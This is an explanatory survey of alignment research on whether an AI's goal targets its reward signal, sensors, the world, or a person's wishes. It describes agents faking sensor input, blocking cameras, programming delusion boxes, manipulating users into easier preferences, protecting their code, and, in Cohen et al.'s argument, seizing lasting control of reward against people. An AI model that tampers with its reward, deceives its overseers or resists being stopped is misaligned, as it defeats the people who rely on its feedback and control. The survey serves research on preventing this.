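# Proximal signals and distal human states as targets of an AI's goal

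## The chain from a person's wishes to a reward signal

People build AI systems to bring about results in the world or to satisfy somebody's wishes, but the systems receive only inputs, such as camera images, typed text, or a number that stands for success. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, therefore face the question of whether a system's goal should concern the input, the event in the world that caused the input, or the wish that made the event worth having. They have studied parts of this question under the headings of environmental goals, reward tampering, and wireheading (an older term for an agent taking control of its own reward signal).

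Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an entry in an online reference work on mathematics and AI alignment, gives a small example. Someone wants a machine to put one apricot on a plate. The machine receives video of the room and a reward signal from a human observer, who presses a button after seeing an apricot on the plate. The sequence below adds the wish at the start and the machine's memory at the end, and makes the wisher and the observer the same woman.

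| Link | How it can come apart from the link before |
|---|---|
| A woman wants an apricot on the plate | (the chain starts here) |
| An apricot lies on the plate | The machine brings a plum, or nothing |
| She sees an apricot | A convincing fake lies there instead |
| She judges that she has what she wanted | She is distracted, or someone has talked her into lower standards |
| She presses the button | Her finger slips, or something else pushes the button |
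| The wire carries a signal | Someone has rewired the button |
| The machine stores the number 1 | A program overwrites the number |

A feedback chain is a sequence of this kind, running from a person's wishes through judgement, action and sensors to the reward or label that the AI receives. A proximal signal is a link close to the AI's own computation, such as the stored number or the camera image. A distal state is far from that computation, such as the apricot or the wish. The terms are relative, so the button press is distal compared with the stored number but proximal compared with the apricot. The chain has two far ends, the apricot and the wish, because the woman's judgement compares what she sees with what she wants.

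As long as every link holds, it makes little practical difference which link the machine's goal refers to. If the observer presses the button only for real apricots, a machine that learns to obtain the reward also learns to supply apricots. The designers meant this to be the only effective route to the reward. Arbital lists other routes open to a more capable machine: making easily made fakes, taking control of the button, altering what a press does to the machine's input, or taking over the input itself.

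The chain can break without the AI causing it. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes an AI that must learn what a strawberry is from two people. One places objects on a pedestal in front of a webcam, and the other presses a button for each strawberry. If the button-presser slips on a banana peel, she can label a scarf as a strawberry by accident. The AI could also break the chain itself, by fooling her with a plastic strawberry or sending a tiny robot to the button. The chain starts before the pedestal, on a strawberry farm, so an AI might take the labels to mean "things that come from strawberry farms". Its goal can therefore be wrong because it targets something too early in the chain, as well as because it targets something too close to the AI.

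The links inside the machine are also physical. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes simulated environments in which the reward has no protected channel. The reward is the difference between the positions of two blocks, a base block and an offset block, along one axis. Software writes a new reward by moving the offset block to a set distance from the base block's original position, and the agent reads the reward from the blocks' current positions. If the agent bumps the offset block, the error lasts only until the next write, but shoving the base block corrupts the reward permanently because the software keeps measuring from that block's original position.

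Their mathematical version separates the feedback the evaluator would truly give from the feedback the agent receives. The evaluator is the person whose judgements supply the reward. The true feedback is D = δ(S, K), where S is the state of the world, K is a query from the agent, and δ is the designer's rule for answering it. The agent receives c(S′, K, D), where S′ is the state one step later and c, the corruption function, represents everything that can go wrong on the way. Since c depends on the state, which the agent's actions change, the agent can influence its own feedback. The state includes the evaluator's mind, so a manipulated evaluator enters the formula in the same place as a broken sensor.

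### What the machine receives and what it infers

Much of the vocabulary here comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from a score. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) describe an agent and an environment that exchange signals. The agent sends actions, and the environment sends back perceptions. Each perception consists of a reward, a number indicating how good the agent's current situation is, and an observation, which is everything else. In their toy example, the agent may perceive "warm" with a reward of 1.0, or "hot" with a reward of 0.3. For the apricot machine, the camera image is the observation and the number from the button is the reward.

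Legg and Hutter chose reward after rejecting two other ways to give an agent a goal. Building the goal in advance would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would require more language ability than they wanted to assume. With a reward channel, the agent always aims to collect as much reward as possible, while the causes of reward can vary from task to task. Language models have since made it easy to explain a goal in words, but a system can fully understand a request without having it as its goal.

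Legg and Hutter also saw the weak point of this arrangement. Strictly speaking, they wrote, reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and an agent with complete control over the environment could award itself the maximum reward. A more accurate framework would contain a separate goal system that interprets the environment and issues the reward. In the apricot case, that system is the woman with the button. Legg and Hutter included the goal system in the environment for convenience.

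Many systems also have a world model, an internal account of how the world works and what the system's actions would cause. It contains latent variables, which are quantities the model infers from its observations rather than observing directly. When a jug blocks the camera's view of the plate, a good world model still contains an apricot, because nothing has removed it. The woman's wish is also latent, and it is harder to infer because no camera angle shows it. The reward is the only part of the chain that the machine can read directly.

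An AI can get a goal through programming or training. Programmers can write a formula that scores outcomes and attach a planner that searches for actions whose outcomes score highly. In training, a learning algorithm strengthens whatever internal processes led to reward, and a goal may form as a result. Nobody has written that goal down, so the trainers have to find out afterwards what it is.

*Reward button alignment*, an essay about hypothetical AI systems that learn somewhat as brains do, describes how training could shape such a system's goals. In its example, designers connect the reward function, the code that issues the reward, to a button on a wall. The AI already understands the world fairly well and watches the button on video. The essay predicts that after a few presses the AI will want people to press the button, because it sees a press just before each reward. If the designers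 instead hid the button and delivered the reward directly after the AI sent a good email, the AI would come to find sending the email satisfying. People score the AI's work in both arrangements, but the AI would acquire a different goal depending on what it can see of the process.

A commenter on the essay was less sure that the button would remain the target, because a clever enough system might generalise to something nearby, such as the internal state that a press produces. Both sides were reasoning about systems nobody had built, and their disagreement shows how loosely a reward function constrains the goal a system learns in training.

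### What a goal is about, where to find it, and what drives training

Discussions of the feedback chain often conflate three questions: what the goal is about, where information about the goal is found, and which physical signal drives training.

An exchange under the post *How I think about alignment* distinguishes the first two. The post traces a causal chain from values encoded somewhere in a person's brain, through her actions and her dealings with an AI, to what the AI does. A commenter objected that some of the content of those values might lie outside the brain, most likely in a civilisation's culture. The writer answered that people can obviously care about more than their own brain states. The commenter agreed, but said the objection was about where one must look to learn what the goals are.

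The commenter gave the example of a person whose goals are stored on an external hard drive, while her brain contains only the drive's name. Nobody could recover her goals by studying her brain alone, yet those goals need not be about hard drives. Conversely, a person might value hard drives very highly, and someone could learn this from her brain without examining any drive. In symbols, u = t(E), where E is the environment, t is a method for finding the goal in it, and u is the resulting utility function, a rule that scores outcomes by how desirable they are. Obtaining u from the environment is a different operation from applying u to the environment, which the commenter wrote as t(E)(E).

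An AI could therefore read a goal from a brain even if the goal is not about brains. The goal here is about fruit, although the information about the apricot is in the woman's head and she expresses it through her words and button presses.

Kumar and colleagues distinguish reward as evaluation, which measures how well an agent does the intended task, from reward as feedback, the training signal the agent learns from. The agent never sees the evaluation measure and cannot influence it. The designer chooses the feedback, which need not be a reward. The evaluator could instead demonstrate the task or advise on actions the agent has not taken. The designer can replace one kind of feedback with another without changing the task.

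A system whose training is driven by a stored number does not necessarily have a goal about that number, but good behaviour in training does not show that its goal is about anything beyond the number. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) describes a hypothetical system that is trained, using a camera, a scale and human labels, to put food in a room. An object of the right weight that looks like a sandwich to both the camera and the human would fit the training data as well as a sandwich does.

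The same ambiguity arises in language models that write code. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the example of a model that comes to believe its grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact alternative to ordinary loops, and starts writing them. The model may be trying to satisfy the grader, but it may equally have inferred that the user wants list comprehensions too. To distinguish these explanations, the study gives the model opposing beliefs about what the grader and the user want, so that its code cannot satisfy both.

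### The apricot and the wish

A goal beyond the proximal signals can refer to a state of the world, such as the apricot being on the plate, or to a state of a person, such as her wish for it. If the woman discovers that she is allergic to apricots and no longer wants them, a machine whose goal is to give her what she wants will stop delivering them, while a machine whose goal is the apricot on the plate will continue. The main attraction of a goal that refers to her wishes is that she does not have to foresee every circumstance when she sets it.

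The difficulty is that the target is now part of the feedback chain. Unlike an apricot, the woman presses the button herself, so much of what the machine learns about her wish comes from her own reports, and the machine's actions can change both the reports and the wish. A machine with a goal about apricots fails if it turns the apricot into a plum. But a machine with the goal of giving the woman what she wants would, on a careless reading of that goal, succeed by making her want an empty plate instead of an apricot.

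*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, gives the example of a drug that makes people care only about the drug. An AI that had correctly identified humans as the source of value could still have reason to give them the drug, because their new preferences would be easy to satisfy. Kumar and colleagues describe a milder case, in which a personal assistant learns from its user's feedback and makes him dependent on addictive games. His preferences become easier to predict and satisfy, and he gives the assistant higher ratings. This happens without anyone tampering with the reward mechanism, and his reports of satisfaction may be sincere.

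Giving the button to an evaluator other than the operator, the person whose wishes the AI should serve, solves only part of the problem. For example, a contractor who rates an AI's answers on behalf of its users can be wrong about what they want, and the AI can still change the users.

Another response is to fix the target at a point in time. In the assistant example, Kumar and colleagues define the true reward by the user's idealised preferences before any manipulation. This rules out the addictive games by definition, but somebody has to decide which influences count as manipulation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly construct their preferences as they interact with AI systems. It contends that once designers model that process, the aim of alignment remains underdetermined until they decide which changes count as improvements. A woman who asks an AI to teach her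 about music will probably come to want different music, and she may be glad of it. Unlike a machine whose goal is the apricot, a machine whose goal is her wish needs a rule for telling that change from the one the drug produces.

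## Goals about the world rather than about sensor readings

A goal about the apricot avoids the complications of a goal about the woman's wish, but designers still have to give the machine that goal through the inputs it receives. Arbital and Taylor et al. treat this as the problem of environmental goals, meaning goals about states of the world outside the AI.

Designers can make cheating harder by adding a second camera, a scale and a guard on the button, but a sufficiently capable machine could still fool them all together. Taylor and colleagues want a system that would give the plan "fool all sensors at once" a low score even if it had found a way to carry the plan out.

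### The apricot problem in miniature

Arbital states the problem in a form simple enough to program. Hidden variables E₁ to Eₙ describe the environment at each time step. The agent receives a complex percept S, which corresponds to the camera image, and a simple reward R. It then outputs an action A, which combines with the current environment to produce the next one. The designers' goal concerns E₁, which represents the apricot on the plate.

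During an initial training phase, the designers restrict A to a range in which E₁ to Eₘ vary, the other variables stay at zero, and R equals E₁. When the designers lift the restriction, the agent can change the other variables too. Some of their values produce reward without any apricot and with less effort.

Suppose E₁ is whether a real apricot is on the plate, E₂ is whether a lamp is on, and E₃ is whether a wax apricot is on the plate. The reward R is 1 if either kind of apricot is there, and someone clears the plate after each reward. Actions are numbers from 0 to 1, which the designers cap at 0.5 during training. An action of 0.4 fetches a real apricot in ten steps. After the designers remove the cap, 0.7 fetches a real apricot in five steps, and 0.9 puts down a wax one in two.

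| Behaviour after the cap comes off | Rewards in 100 steps | Real apricots in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep using 0.4 | 10 | 10 |
| Switch to 0.7 | 20 | 20 |
| Switch to 0.9 | 50 | 0 |

Under the cap, an agent pursuing R and an agent pursuing E₁ both deliver ten apricots per hundred steps, so their behaviour in training does not distinguish them. Arbital predicts that ordinary training would produce an agent that supplies apricots at first and later switches to the easier route. The desired agent would switch to 0.7. An agent that stayed at 0.4 would be harmless but would fail the test, because Arbital requires the agent to use its wider range of action to serve the intended goal better.

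If some part of the camera image always matched E₁, an agent could pass the test by pursuing that part, and the experimenters would mistake a goal about pixels for a goal about apricots. So at some point in training, the agent must also be able to interfere with S, for example by putting a television screen in front of the camera.

The example also supports an objection to treating the problem as a search for a better reward function. The rule for R never changes, yet it favours apricots while the cap is on and wax once it is off. When reward is based on observations, the behaviour that scores best depends on what the agent can do and how the environment responds, so nobody can identify that behaviour from the rule alone. Even a perfectly wise judge would face this difficulty when grading single camera frames. A black frame could mean that night has fallen or that the agent has covered the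 lens, and the judge would have to give both the same grade. The objection is weaker if each observation reveals the full state of the environment, or if the judge grades long recordings instead of frames. It also concerns only which behaviour earns the most reward, and a trained system may not pursue reward at all.

### The delusion box

The numbers in the table rest on the assumption that cheating is easy. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) argues that several kinds of agent would cheat under much more general conditions. The paper models its agents on AIXI, a theoretical agent that weighs every computable environment consistent with its experience and takes the action with the highest expected score. No real computer could run AIXI, but it shows what ideal planning would lead to.

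Their delusion box sits between the world and the agent's senses. Each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary move and a program for the box. The program d turns the world's output oᵉ into the observation the agent receives, o = d(oᵉ). At the start, d passes everything through unchanged.

A reward-seeking agent can program the box to report the maximum reward of 1 at every step. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects from honest work. Using the box is worth at least P. Honest work is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes a perfect reward if there is no box. The agent therefore switches to the box, at the latest, when P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). This threshold is about 67% if the average honest reward is 0.5, and about 91% if it is 0.9. Raising the average reward for honest work delays the switch, but if that average is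 below 1, enough exploration can still push P past the threshold.

Replacing the reward with a fixed goal does not help if the goal is still about observations. Ring and Orseau consider an agent that can reach its goal once and whose score halves with every step it takes. If reaching the goal takes ten steps in the real world, but a sequence of three observations would satisfy it, the agent uses the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁷ (about 0.8%). A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation, also uses the box, because it can make the box's output perfectly predictable but cannot do the same for the world.

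The exception is a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. It learns nothing new about the outside world from the output of its own program, so it has no lasting use for the box. Ring and Orseau concluded that such an agent might be the most suitable design for a general AI. But few people want an AI only to gather knowledge, and Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, sought a remedy that would work for goals people choose.

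Ring and Orseau presented these results as statements with supporting arguments, and gave full proofs only where they could. The arguments assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists. Under that assumption, the argument about the reward-seeker is hard to dispute, because the box provides exactly what the agent is scored on. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this type, includes a grid with a tile that lets the agent replace every later reward with the largest number the program can handle, about 10¹⁶.

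An agent that has fixed its own reward at the maximum may still act to protect its code. Ring and Orseau also considered agents whose code the environment can rewrite. In a simplified case, they argued that the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only purpose is to preserve its code, because its reward can fall only if it loses the program that keeps it at the maximum. This agent needs to falsify only its reward, so it can still observe the world accurately. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents also have to replace their observations, which prevents them from detecting threats.

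### Scoring the model instead of the observations

Hibbard's remedy is to compute the agent's score from its model of the world. He compares this to his concern for his dogs when they are out of sight. He believes they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about the dogs in his mental model rather than any current sight or sound of them.

The method has two steps. The agent first looks for the model q that best explains its history h of actions and observations, with a preference for shorter models. It then scores the hidden states that the model infers:

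u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

Here z is one possible history of the model's hidden states, P(z | h, q) is its probability given everything the agent has done and seen, and u_q is the value the designers place on it. If an apricot on the plate is worth 1 and the model gives a 90% probability that one is there, the score is 0.9. The record h includes the agent's actions, so if the agent has put down a wax copy, a good model will give a real apricot a probability near zero however convincing the camera image is.

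One of Hibbard's two worked examples has a hidden variable that keeps its value for four steps at a time and then takes a new value at random. The agent scores a point whenever it correctly guesses the next value. It can override its sensor with any reading it chooses. If it leaves the sensor alone, it is right on three steps out of four and has an even chance on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it keeps the override on, it loses track of the variable and its average falls to 0.5, so it leaves the override off. If the designers had scored the guess against the sensor reading instead, the agent could have used the override to score 1 every time.

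In the other example, the sensors never detect the variable that matters. The agent observes two of three variables. Together, the three cycle through seven configurations, with a 1% chance of disruption at each step. If the agent overrides its sensors for a few steps and then stops, the cycle usually resumes at the point it would have reached without the override. Something the sensors don't detect must have continued the cycle, so the shortest adequate model contains hidden variables, and the agent's score can be based on one of them.

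The method removes the motive for self-deception because a false reading no longer raises the score. In an unpredictable world, it also gives the agent a reason to keep its sensors working, because the agent needs accurate estimates to choose well. That reason disappears in a fully predictable world, where, Hibbard notes, an agent with an accurate model gains nothing from further observation. He also proves that the agent will not rewrite its own utility function to delude itself later, provided that it modifies itself only when the change is strictly better by its current standards and that the environment cannot read or alter its program.

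Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove the result for a broad class of agents. The examples are also easier than the apricot problem in an important respect, because the agent only guesses at the hidden variable and cannot change it. It therefore has no chance to produce a counterfeit that its model might misclassify as the real thing.

The method also depends on the quality of the model. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2013) replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will have worse problems than self-deception. For example, a man who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while drying his hair. This is a fair answer for gross errors, but a model can predict the world very well and still leave the designers unsure which of its variables represents the apricot.

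### Finding the apricot in a learned model

Designers have to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model, so they cannot name a variable in that model. Hibbard has them write a specification, such as a person's name, address and photographs, which the agent later matches to something in the model. He assumes that matching algorithms exist and does not discuss how they work. In his examples the specifications are short phrases, such as "the environment variable that is observed", and each fits exactly one variable. If a specification fits nothing, the agent fails or keeps looking. A specification that fits the wrong thing is more dangerous, because the agent will competently pursue the wrong thing.

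Taylor and colleagues suggest defining the goal by example. A person puts a sandwich in the room while the system watches, and the system then records G, the state it believes the world is in. Its goal is to bring about states similar to G. To measure similarity, it compresses each state S into a short list of features φ(S) and scores the state by how close φ(S) is to φ(G).

Whether the goal can distinguish a real sandwich from faked sensor readings depends on the features used to define it. In state A there is a real sandwich. In state B a printed photograph hangs in front of the camera, a rock of the right weight lies on the scale, and the system has tricked the human into pressing the button. The sensor readings are now the same in both states, but the system would see different things if it moved the camera, so features chosen to predict future observations should distinguish A from B.

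Features meant to identify state A, in which there is a real sandwich, may fail on state C, in which the system has unplugged its sensors and connected itself to a delusion box that imitates A whatever it does next. Taylor and colleagues propose looking at the moment before C, when the system could still back out and see that there was no sandwich. The features of that moment should be far from those of A. If the designers allow features to change only slowly, the features of C must stay close to those of the moment before it, and therefore far from those of A. They present this as an idea that still needs formal and experimental work. But a real sandwich can also arrive suddenly, so a rule strict enough to exclude the jump into C might exclude real deliveries too.

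An informal proposal, *Half-baked idea*, would have the AI look for the world model containing the most objects that behave like the things on camera, for instance by moving continuously at similar speeds. Its writer hopes this would favour real animals over their images, because the world contains many such objects that never appear on screen. A commenter replied that these properties might fit atoms or individual cells just as well, and that the method leaves too much work to whoever writes the list of properties.

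Specifying a goal with human-labelled examples creates a further problem. *Stable Pointers to Value II* points out that the goal "whatever the humans labelled as a bridge" fits the labels at least as well as "a bridge" does.

### Pointing at the cause or training against tampering

Arbital describes two approaches to the toy problem. In one, causal identification, researchers would try to make the agent pursue E₁, the hidden cause of its percepts. They would simplify the problem by assuming that the environment is a network of variables with known kinds of causal links. They would then look for a training method that singles out E₁ while the agent is passive and produces an agent that keeps pursuing E₁ once it can break the link between E₁ and its senses.

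The alternative is to train the agent not to tamper. The designers repeatedly widen the agent's range of action, each time giving it an easier way to get R without an apricot. In the early rounds, they use an extra signal, Q, to show the agent when it has obtained R by a fake route. They then switch Q off, continue widening the range, and see whether the agent has learned to avoid tampering in general. They cannot leave Q on permanently because a capable enough agent would eventually find a way to tamper with Q too.

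Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI alignment, prefers causal identification. On the Arbital page, he imagines that someone else starts interfering with the reward button. An agent that has identified the apricot would probably keep producing apricots, but an agent that has learned to avoid tampering may have learned only to refrain from a particular kind of interference of its own, which would leave it without guidance when someone else interferes.

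*Stable Pointers to Value II* gives a second reason. Designers cannot list in advance every trick a system might discover, and the list becomes less adequate as the system grows more capable. A system whose goal refers to a bridge in its world model could reject a new trick because the plan builds no bridge. This advantage depends on the system having picked out the right thing in its model, and that matching problem is unsolved.

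Yudkowsky still thought the training approach was worth trying, because nobody had tried it and it might reveal something interesting. He also thought it was probably much closer to something researchers could run with the software of the time. He wrote that, at best, an agent might learn to identify causes to solve the avoidance task. An experimenter could check for this by adding the outside interference from his example to the test.

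### Attempts to build it

The Arbital page says that nobody had tested its toy problem. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) set out what a convincing demonstration would need. The algorithm must have a causal model of its environment and be able to form concepts at any level of that model, including raw sense data. It must be able to learn and pursue a goal, and also to spoof its own senses or make fake objects. It must then pursue only the real thing, even though it could fake it.

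The closest experiments are based on a puzzle that Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2015. A robot on a grid should push exactly one block into a hole. A camera monitors the bottom row and ends the episode when it detects a block going in, but the robot can obstruct the camera's view with another block and keep scoring. *DQN agent in toy control problem* describes an early version with a five-by-seven grid, six blocks and a small neural network that learned by trial and error. The agent seemed to learn to push a block into the hole within 3,000 actions, and to push a block into the bottom row first by 30,000. According to the page, it is hard to tell what the network had learned.

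In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) built a smaller version called Camera Dropbox, in which the agent earns 1 point for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 points for each step. They computed the best behaviour for agents that look different numbers of steps ahead. Agents with a long horizon blocked the camera and pushed in both boxes. Agents that considered only the next step, and received an overseer's approval for moves likely to be useful later, pushed in one box and stopped.

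*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports results from the neural-network runs that Farquhar's team released. Ordinary training ended with camera-blocking in 91.5% of cases and the intended behaviour in 7.7%. Short-sighted training with exact approval ended with camera-blocking in 0% and the intended behaviour in 99.9%. When Heath replaced the exact approval with a learned approximation, the best version still produced no camera-blocking, but it did the task properly only 11.9% of the time. This low figure probably reflects unfinished learning, since Heath's runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original.

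These results show that an agent rewarded over a long horizon will disable a sensor when doing so increases its reward, and that a short horizon can remove the gain. They provide little evidence about whether an agent can acquire a goal about the world. Farquhar and colleagues calculated the exact approval from a policy that already did the task correctly, so the agent never had to work out what the designers wanted. Camera Dropbox also has no counterpart to the wax apricot, since both boxes really go into the hole and the camera only stops the episode. It also lacks a restricted training phase in which the intended goal and the reward agree. The commenter on *Half-baked idea* was generally unpersuaded by grid demonstrations because the designer of a grid has already decided what counts as a block, which often lets researchers skip the hard part.

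## Why the evidence favours the link nearest the machine

An AI that learns its goal from labels or rewards has to work out which link in the feedback chain they refer to. More data will not necessarily help, because the links nearest the machine tend to fit the data at least as well as the links people care about, even when the AI only observes. An AI that can also experiment may find further evidence for the near links by separating them from the far ones and checking which its reward follows.

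### Strawberries and button presses

In the strawberry case, one person places objects on a pedestal and another presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry. Yudkowsky compares this label to a pointing finger. The people want the AI to look at the strawberry, but the label it receives results from the second person's judgement and the movement of her hand.

Suppose the AI sees 1,000 cases. In 400 there is a real strawberry, and she presses the button every time. In 20 a convincing fake fools her into pressing it. In 10 she is looking at something else, such as a scarf, and her finger slips. In the other 570 she correctly leaves the button alone. The AI could explain the labels with any of three concepts:

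| Concept | Errors on fakes | Errors on slips | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Strawberry" | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| "Looks like a strawberry to her" | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| "Button pressed" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pattern follows from a general fact about causal chains. A nearer cause screens off a farther one if, once you know the nearer cause, the farther one doesn't help you predict the effect. In the notation of LessWrong's *Screening off*, this means P(L | B & S) = P(L | B), where L is a positive label, B is a button press and S is a strawberry. An AI that knows only that there is no strawberry should expect a positive label in 30 of 600 cases, or 5%. If it also knows that she pressed the button, it should be certain of a positive label, whether or not there is a strawberry.

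The best prediction from the nearer link is therefore never worse than the best from the farther one. Predicting the label from the strawberry alone requires averaging over what she might do next, and knowing the press removes that uncertainty. This holds only if the strawberry affects the label solely through the button. If a second camera also contributed to the label, the strawberry could add information that the press lacked.

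Yudkowsky argues that a concept about button presses already covers the effect of strawberries, because strawberries cause button presses, but a concept about strawberries doesn't cover a press that happened because someone slipped on a banana peel on the control-room floor.

The zero in the table assumes that the AI can observe the button, or at least the peel. If it sees only the pedestal, it cannot predict the slips, and "button pressed" does no better than "looks like a strawberry to her". Random slips are fairly harmless to a learner that sees only the objects. *SIMIT* (2026), a study of image-and-language models that train on examples they generate themselves, cites a 2013 result that label errors unrelated to the input leave the best solution unchanged, even at substantial error rates. If she mislabels one scarf in fifty, "not a strawberry" is still the best label for scarves. The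 fakes are more dangerous because she makes the same mistake about the same kind of object. If every wax strawberry fools her, the data support a rule that counts wax strawberries as strawberries.

Research on AI models that learn from weaker models fits this distinction. These student models can outperform their teachers, so they don't simply learn to reproduce what the teacher would have answered. But according to the theoretical work that *Trust Functions* (2026) reviews, they inherit the teacher's systematic mistakes unless the structure of the data lets them correct those mistakes.

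### Whether simplicity can rescue the strawberry

Learning methods usually favour simple concepts as well as accurate ones, and "strawberry" may be simpler than a theory of what one woman takes for a strawberry. We can compare the two by counting the bits needed to state each concept and list its exceptions. If "strawberry" has 30 exceptions among 1,000 cases, listing them takes about 190 bits. If the theory of her judgement has 10, listing them takes about 78. "Strawberry" then has the shorter total only if the theory takes at least 113 more bits to state.

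If the data are clean, all three concepts fit perfectly and the simplest wins. As data with the same error rates accumulate, it becomes harder for a simpler concept to win if it fits less well. The list of exceptions is roughly ten times as long for 10,000 cases as for 1,000, while the concepts take no more bits to state.

The complexity of the theory also depends on what the AI already knows. An AI that knows nothing about people would have to build a model of the button-presser from scratch, but one that understands people well needs only a few more bits to refer to her judgement. Yudkowsky worries about an AI that understands only strawberries during development and comes to understand the button-presser later. It would behave well while its designers were testing it and acquire a better-fitting concept afterwards.

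Designers could try to rule that concept out. Yudkowsky considers an algorithm that looks for a direct relation between the object and the label and is barred from using its model of the woman or of forces acting on the button. The AI might still learn the excluded concept in another form, defining a strawberry by very complicated properties of the object on the pedestal that amount to a description of how she would react to it. Yudkowsky suggests defences such as capping the complexity of the strawberry concept once the AI has learned it well enough, or forcing everything the AI infers about the woman into one part of its model. He thought machine learning researchers might manage this, but he expected the pressure towards the excluded concept to persist because that concept fits better.

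Another option is to have the AI imitate the approved examples very closely. If people always bought the strawberry at a supermarket, the AI would buy the same brand at the same supermarket. This avoids plastic strawberries but gives up most of what a more capable AI could add. Adding a third person who can overrule the button-presser helps less than it seems to, because the AI can model and fool that person too.

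The AI could also ask which concept people meant. Yudkowsky stresses that it would have to describe the alternatives rather than try them out. The label comes back positive if the AI makes a plastic strawberry good enough to fool the button-presser, and also if it presses the button itself with nothing on the pedestal. Each experiment supports the nearer concept because it interferes with the channel that was supposed to carry the answer.

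### Bridges and labelled bridges

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski considers a system that learns a model of the world purely by prediction, and separately learns from labelled examples which states of that model count as building a bridge. The intended goal is "bridge", and the rival goal is "what humans labelled as a bridge". The rival covers only the physical situations that people recorded as training examples for this system and labelled as bridges. It fits the data at least as well as the intended goal does, even if the designers remove every fake example and labelling mistake.

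Negative examples can correct a concept based on appearance. If a system has learned "looks like a bridge on camera", and the designers show it a television playing a film of a bridge, labelled "not a bridge", it has to revise its concept. But the same example is consistent with "what humans labelled as a bridge", since humans did not label the television as a bridge. To rule out that concept, the designers would need an example that they labelled both "a bridge" and "not a bridge".

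A system need not learn a goal just because it fits the data equally well. The concept "bridge" does not involve labelling sessions, so in clean data a preference for simple concepts may be enough to select it. One commenter on the post asked whether the problem was just a form of overfitting, like an AI that learns the piano in a green room and concludes that playing the piano means playing it in a green room. The comparison is fair, except that designers can fix the piano case by moving the piano, but they cannot remove the labelling process from labelled data.

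As a remedy, Demski proposes having people judge the system's hypotheses as well as its examples. In one version, they classify cases set in imaginary worlds. One such case might be a valley with a bridge across it, in a world where no humans check whether anyone builds bridges. This case fits the hypothesis "bridge" but not "what humans labelled as a bridge", so a person's answer can now distinguish the two.

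But the answers are also labels. A system could explain them by a slightly longer rule about which descriptions people in the real world approve of, and that rule would again fit everything. The remedy therefore works best if people can read the longer rule and reject it, which requires the system to explain its hypotheses in terms they understand. Demski regards that as a large problem in its own right, and he was not sure exactly how the feedback should work. In the comments, he said he shared the intuition that it should be possible to tell the system what mistake it was making without changing the way it gets feedback, but he had come to think that the feedback would have to change.

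### The box and the camera

Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne developed the experimental side of the problem in a 2022 paper, *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Cohen went through the argument in a long interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, titled *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

The argument begins with a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1, showing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the box, software reads the digits, and the agent receives the number as its reward. The box is always right by assumption, so a badly chosen measure can't explain what follows.

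The agent has to learn how its actions affect its reward, and at least two models explain its experience. In the distal model, the reward equals the number on the box, and in the proximal model, it equals the number the camera reads. Cohen took the terms from a philosophical problem about what mental states refer to. An agent that believes the distal model will try to improve the world, while one that believes the proximal model will try to control the camera's view. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, the agent's history fits both models equally well.

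Six premises lead from here to disaster:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent is at least as good as a person at forming hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, which includes testing a hypothesis when the answer is worth more than the test costs.
3. It does not have a very strong initial bias against the proximal model.
4. It can test the two models cheaply.
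5. If it has a wide enough range of actions, some course of action would probably let it take lasting control of its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents, including people who try to stop it.

The first four concern what the agent comes to believe, and the other two how it can act on those beliefs. Cohen argues that the agent would always have a use for more resources, since each extra precaution slightly reduces the chance that something will ever disturb the camera.

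To run the test, the agent puts a sheet of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. If the box shows 0.4 and the paper shows 0.9, the distal model predicts a reward of 0.4 and the proximal model predicts 0.9. The agent receives 0.9, as the proximal model predicted.

Even a strong prior belief does not survive this for long. Suppose the agent starts out with odds of 1,000 to 1 in favour of the distal model. Ordinary experience leaves those odds where they are, however much of it the agent has, because both models predict it equally well. Suppose also that the distal model allows a one-in-a-million chance that a glitch would turn a reward of 0.4 into exactly 0.9, while the proximal model makes 0.9 nearly certain. The new odds are

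(1,000 : 1) × (1/1,000,000) = 1 : 1,000.

One test with a sheet of paper has shifted the agent's odds by a factor of a million, from 1,000 to 1 for the box to 1,000 to 1 for the camera. If the odds had started at a trillion to one for the box, three independent tests of this kind would leave them at a million to one for the camera.

### What the test establishes

The sheet of paper shows that the agent's reward does not always equal the number on the box. It leaves open a third possibility, that the number on the box is what matters and the sheet has corrupted the reading. Similarly, a person who covers a thermometer with her hand sees the reading rise and does not conclude that the weather has changed.

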